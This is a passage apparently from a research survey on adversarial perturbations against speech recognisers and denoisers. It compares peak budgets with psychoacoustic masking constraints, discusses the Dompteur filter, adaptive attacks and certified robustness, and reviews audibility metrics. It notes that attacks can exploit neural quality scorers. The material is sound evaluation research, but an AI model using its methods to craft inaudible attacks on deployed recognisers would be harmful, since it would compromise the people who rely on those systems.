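Other cover sounds weaken the defence. When the attacker used music and Φ was 0, all 50 attacks succeeded with an average segmental SNR of 26.4 dB, compared with 23.3 dB for the attack without masking on ordinary Kaldi. Results from the adaptive attack may also understate the danger, because a better search might find quieter examples. The attack sets the gradient to zero for every component that the filter currently removes, so the gradient doesn't reflect cases where making a component slightly stronger would get it past the filter.

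Dompteur therefore weakens attacks that rely on staying below a known hearing threshold, but hearing models are still useful in evaluation. An evaluator has to include the filter in the attack and then check whether the successful perturbations are audible. The failure of a masked attack on a filtered recogniser is weak evidence of robustness, because the filter may have removed a perturbation designed for another system.

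### What each constraint offers an evaluator

A peak budget is easy to reproduce because anyone with the original and attacked recordings can subtract one from the other and check the largest change. Reproducing a masking constraint also requires the window length, the assumed playback level, the rules for choosing maskers, any tolerance and the method of enforcement. If these details differ, the same perturbation can be allowed under one implementation but not another.

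A peak budget also suits mathematical proofs of robustness, which must cover every allowed perturbation, not just those an attack finds. Each sample can vary independently within a known interval, so a program can calculate how far each layer's outputs could change. If every output within the final ranges gives the same transcript, no perturbation within the budget can change it. The ranges may become too wide to prove anything, especially in a large model.

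Proofs of robustness are possible under masking constraints. If the thresholds stay fixed, capping every frequency bin makes the set of allowed perturbations convex, meaning that any weighted average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed. Convexity often makes such proofs easier to compute. But the windows overlap, so the limits link thousands of samples, and the thresholds change with every recording. A proof for a small peak budget doesn't cover a masked attack, because the attack's peak may be much higher during a loud vowel.

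The main advantage of a hearing model is that its limits depend on the recording, allowing more perturbation where the speech can hide it. This dependence also complicates comparisons between recordings. A recogniser may appear less robust on noisy speech partly because the background noise allows a larger perturbation. Evaluators comparing defences can avoid this problem by using the same recordings and thresholds throughout. To find out whether an inaudible attack exists, they also need a realistic playback level and a listening test.

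A masking constraint is especially restrictive for universal perturbations, because several recordings must hide the same perturbation. To meet this requirement, Schwarzer and colleagues used the lowest of the recordings' masking thresholds at every moment and frequency. The resulting perturbations only slightly reduced the quality of the denoisers' output. A fixed ε does not become tighter as recordings are added, but the perturbation may be audible in some of them.

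### Measures in recent work

Work from 2025 and 2026 often uses automatic scores to support claims about audibility. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* reports STOI, the intelligibility score, alongside its peak budgets, while Xie and colleagues set a minimum SNR. Schwarzer and colleagues report STOI and four other measures:

- ViSQOL, which compares the spectrograms of the original and altered speech to estimate quality.
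- NISQA and DNSMOS, neural networks that rate speech quality without access to the original.
- The accuracy of Whisper's transcript.

On these measures, the attacked inputs scored about the same as the clean ones, while the denoisers' outputs scored far worse. This supports the claim that the attack damaged the output much more than the input. But Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no ABX test, so their claim that the perturbations are imperceptible is based on the lowered thresholds, the scores and the audio samples they published.

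Schwarzer and colleagues couldn't use the quality measure PESQ because its owners didn't grant them an academic licence. They also considered DNSMOS, NISQA and Whisper's error rate as targets for the attack, but found that the attack learned to fool the scoring network instead of making the speech unintelligible. The same could happen if an attacker used a neural quality score to limit the perturbation, since the search might find noise that the network rates as clean but a listener can plainly hear.
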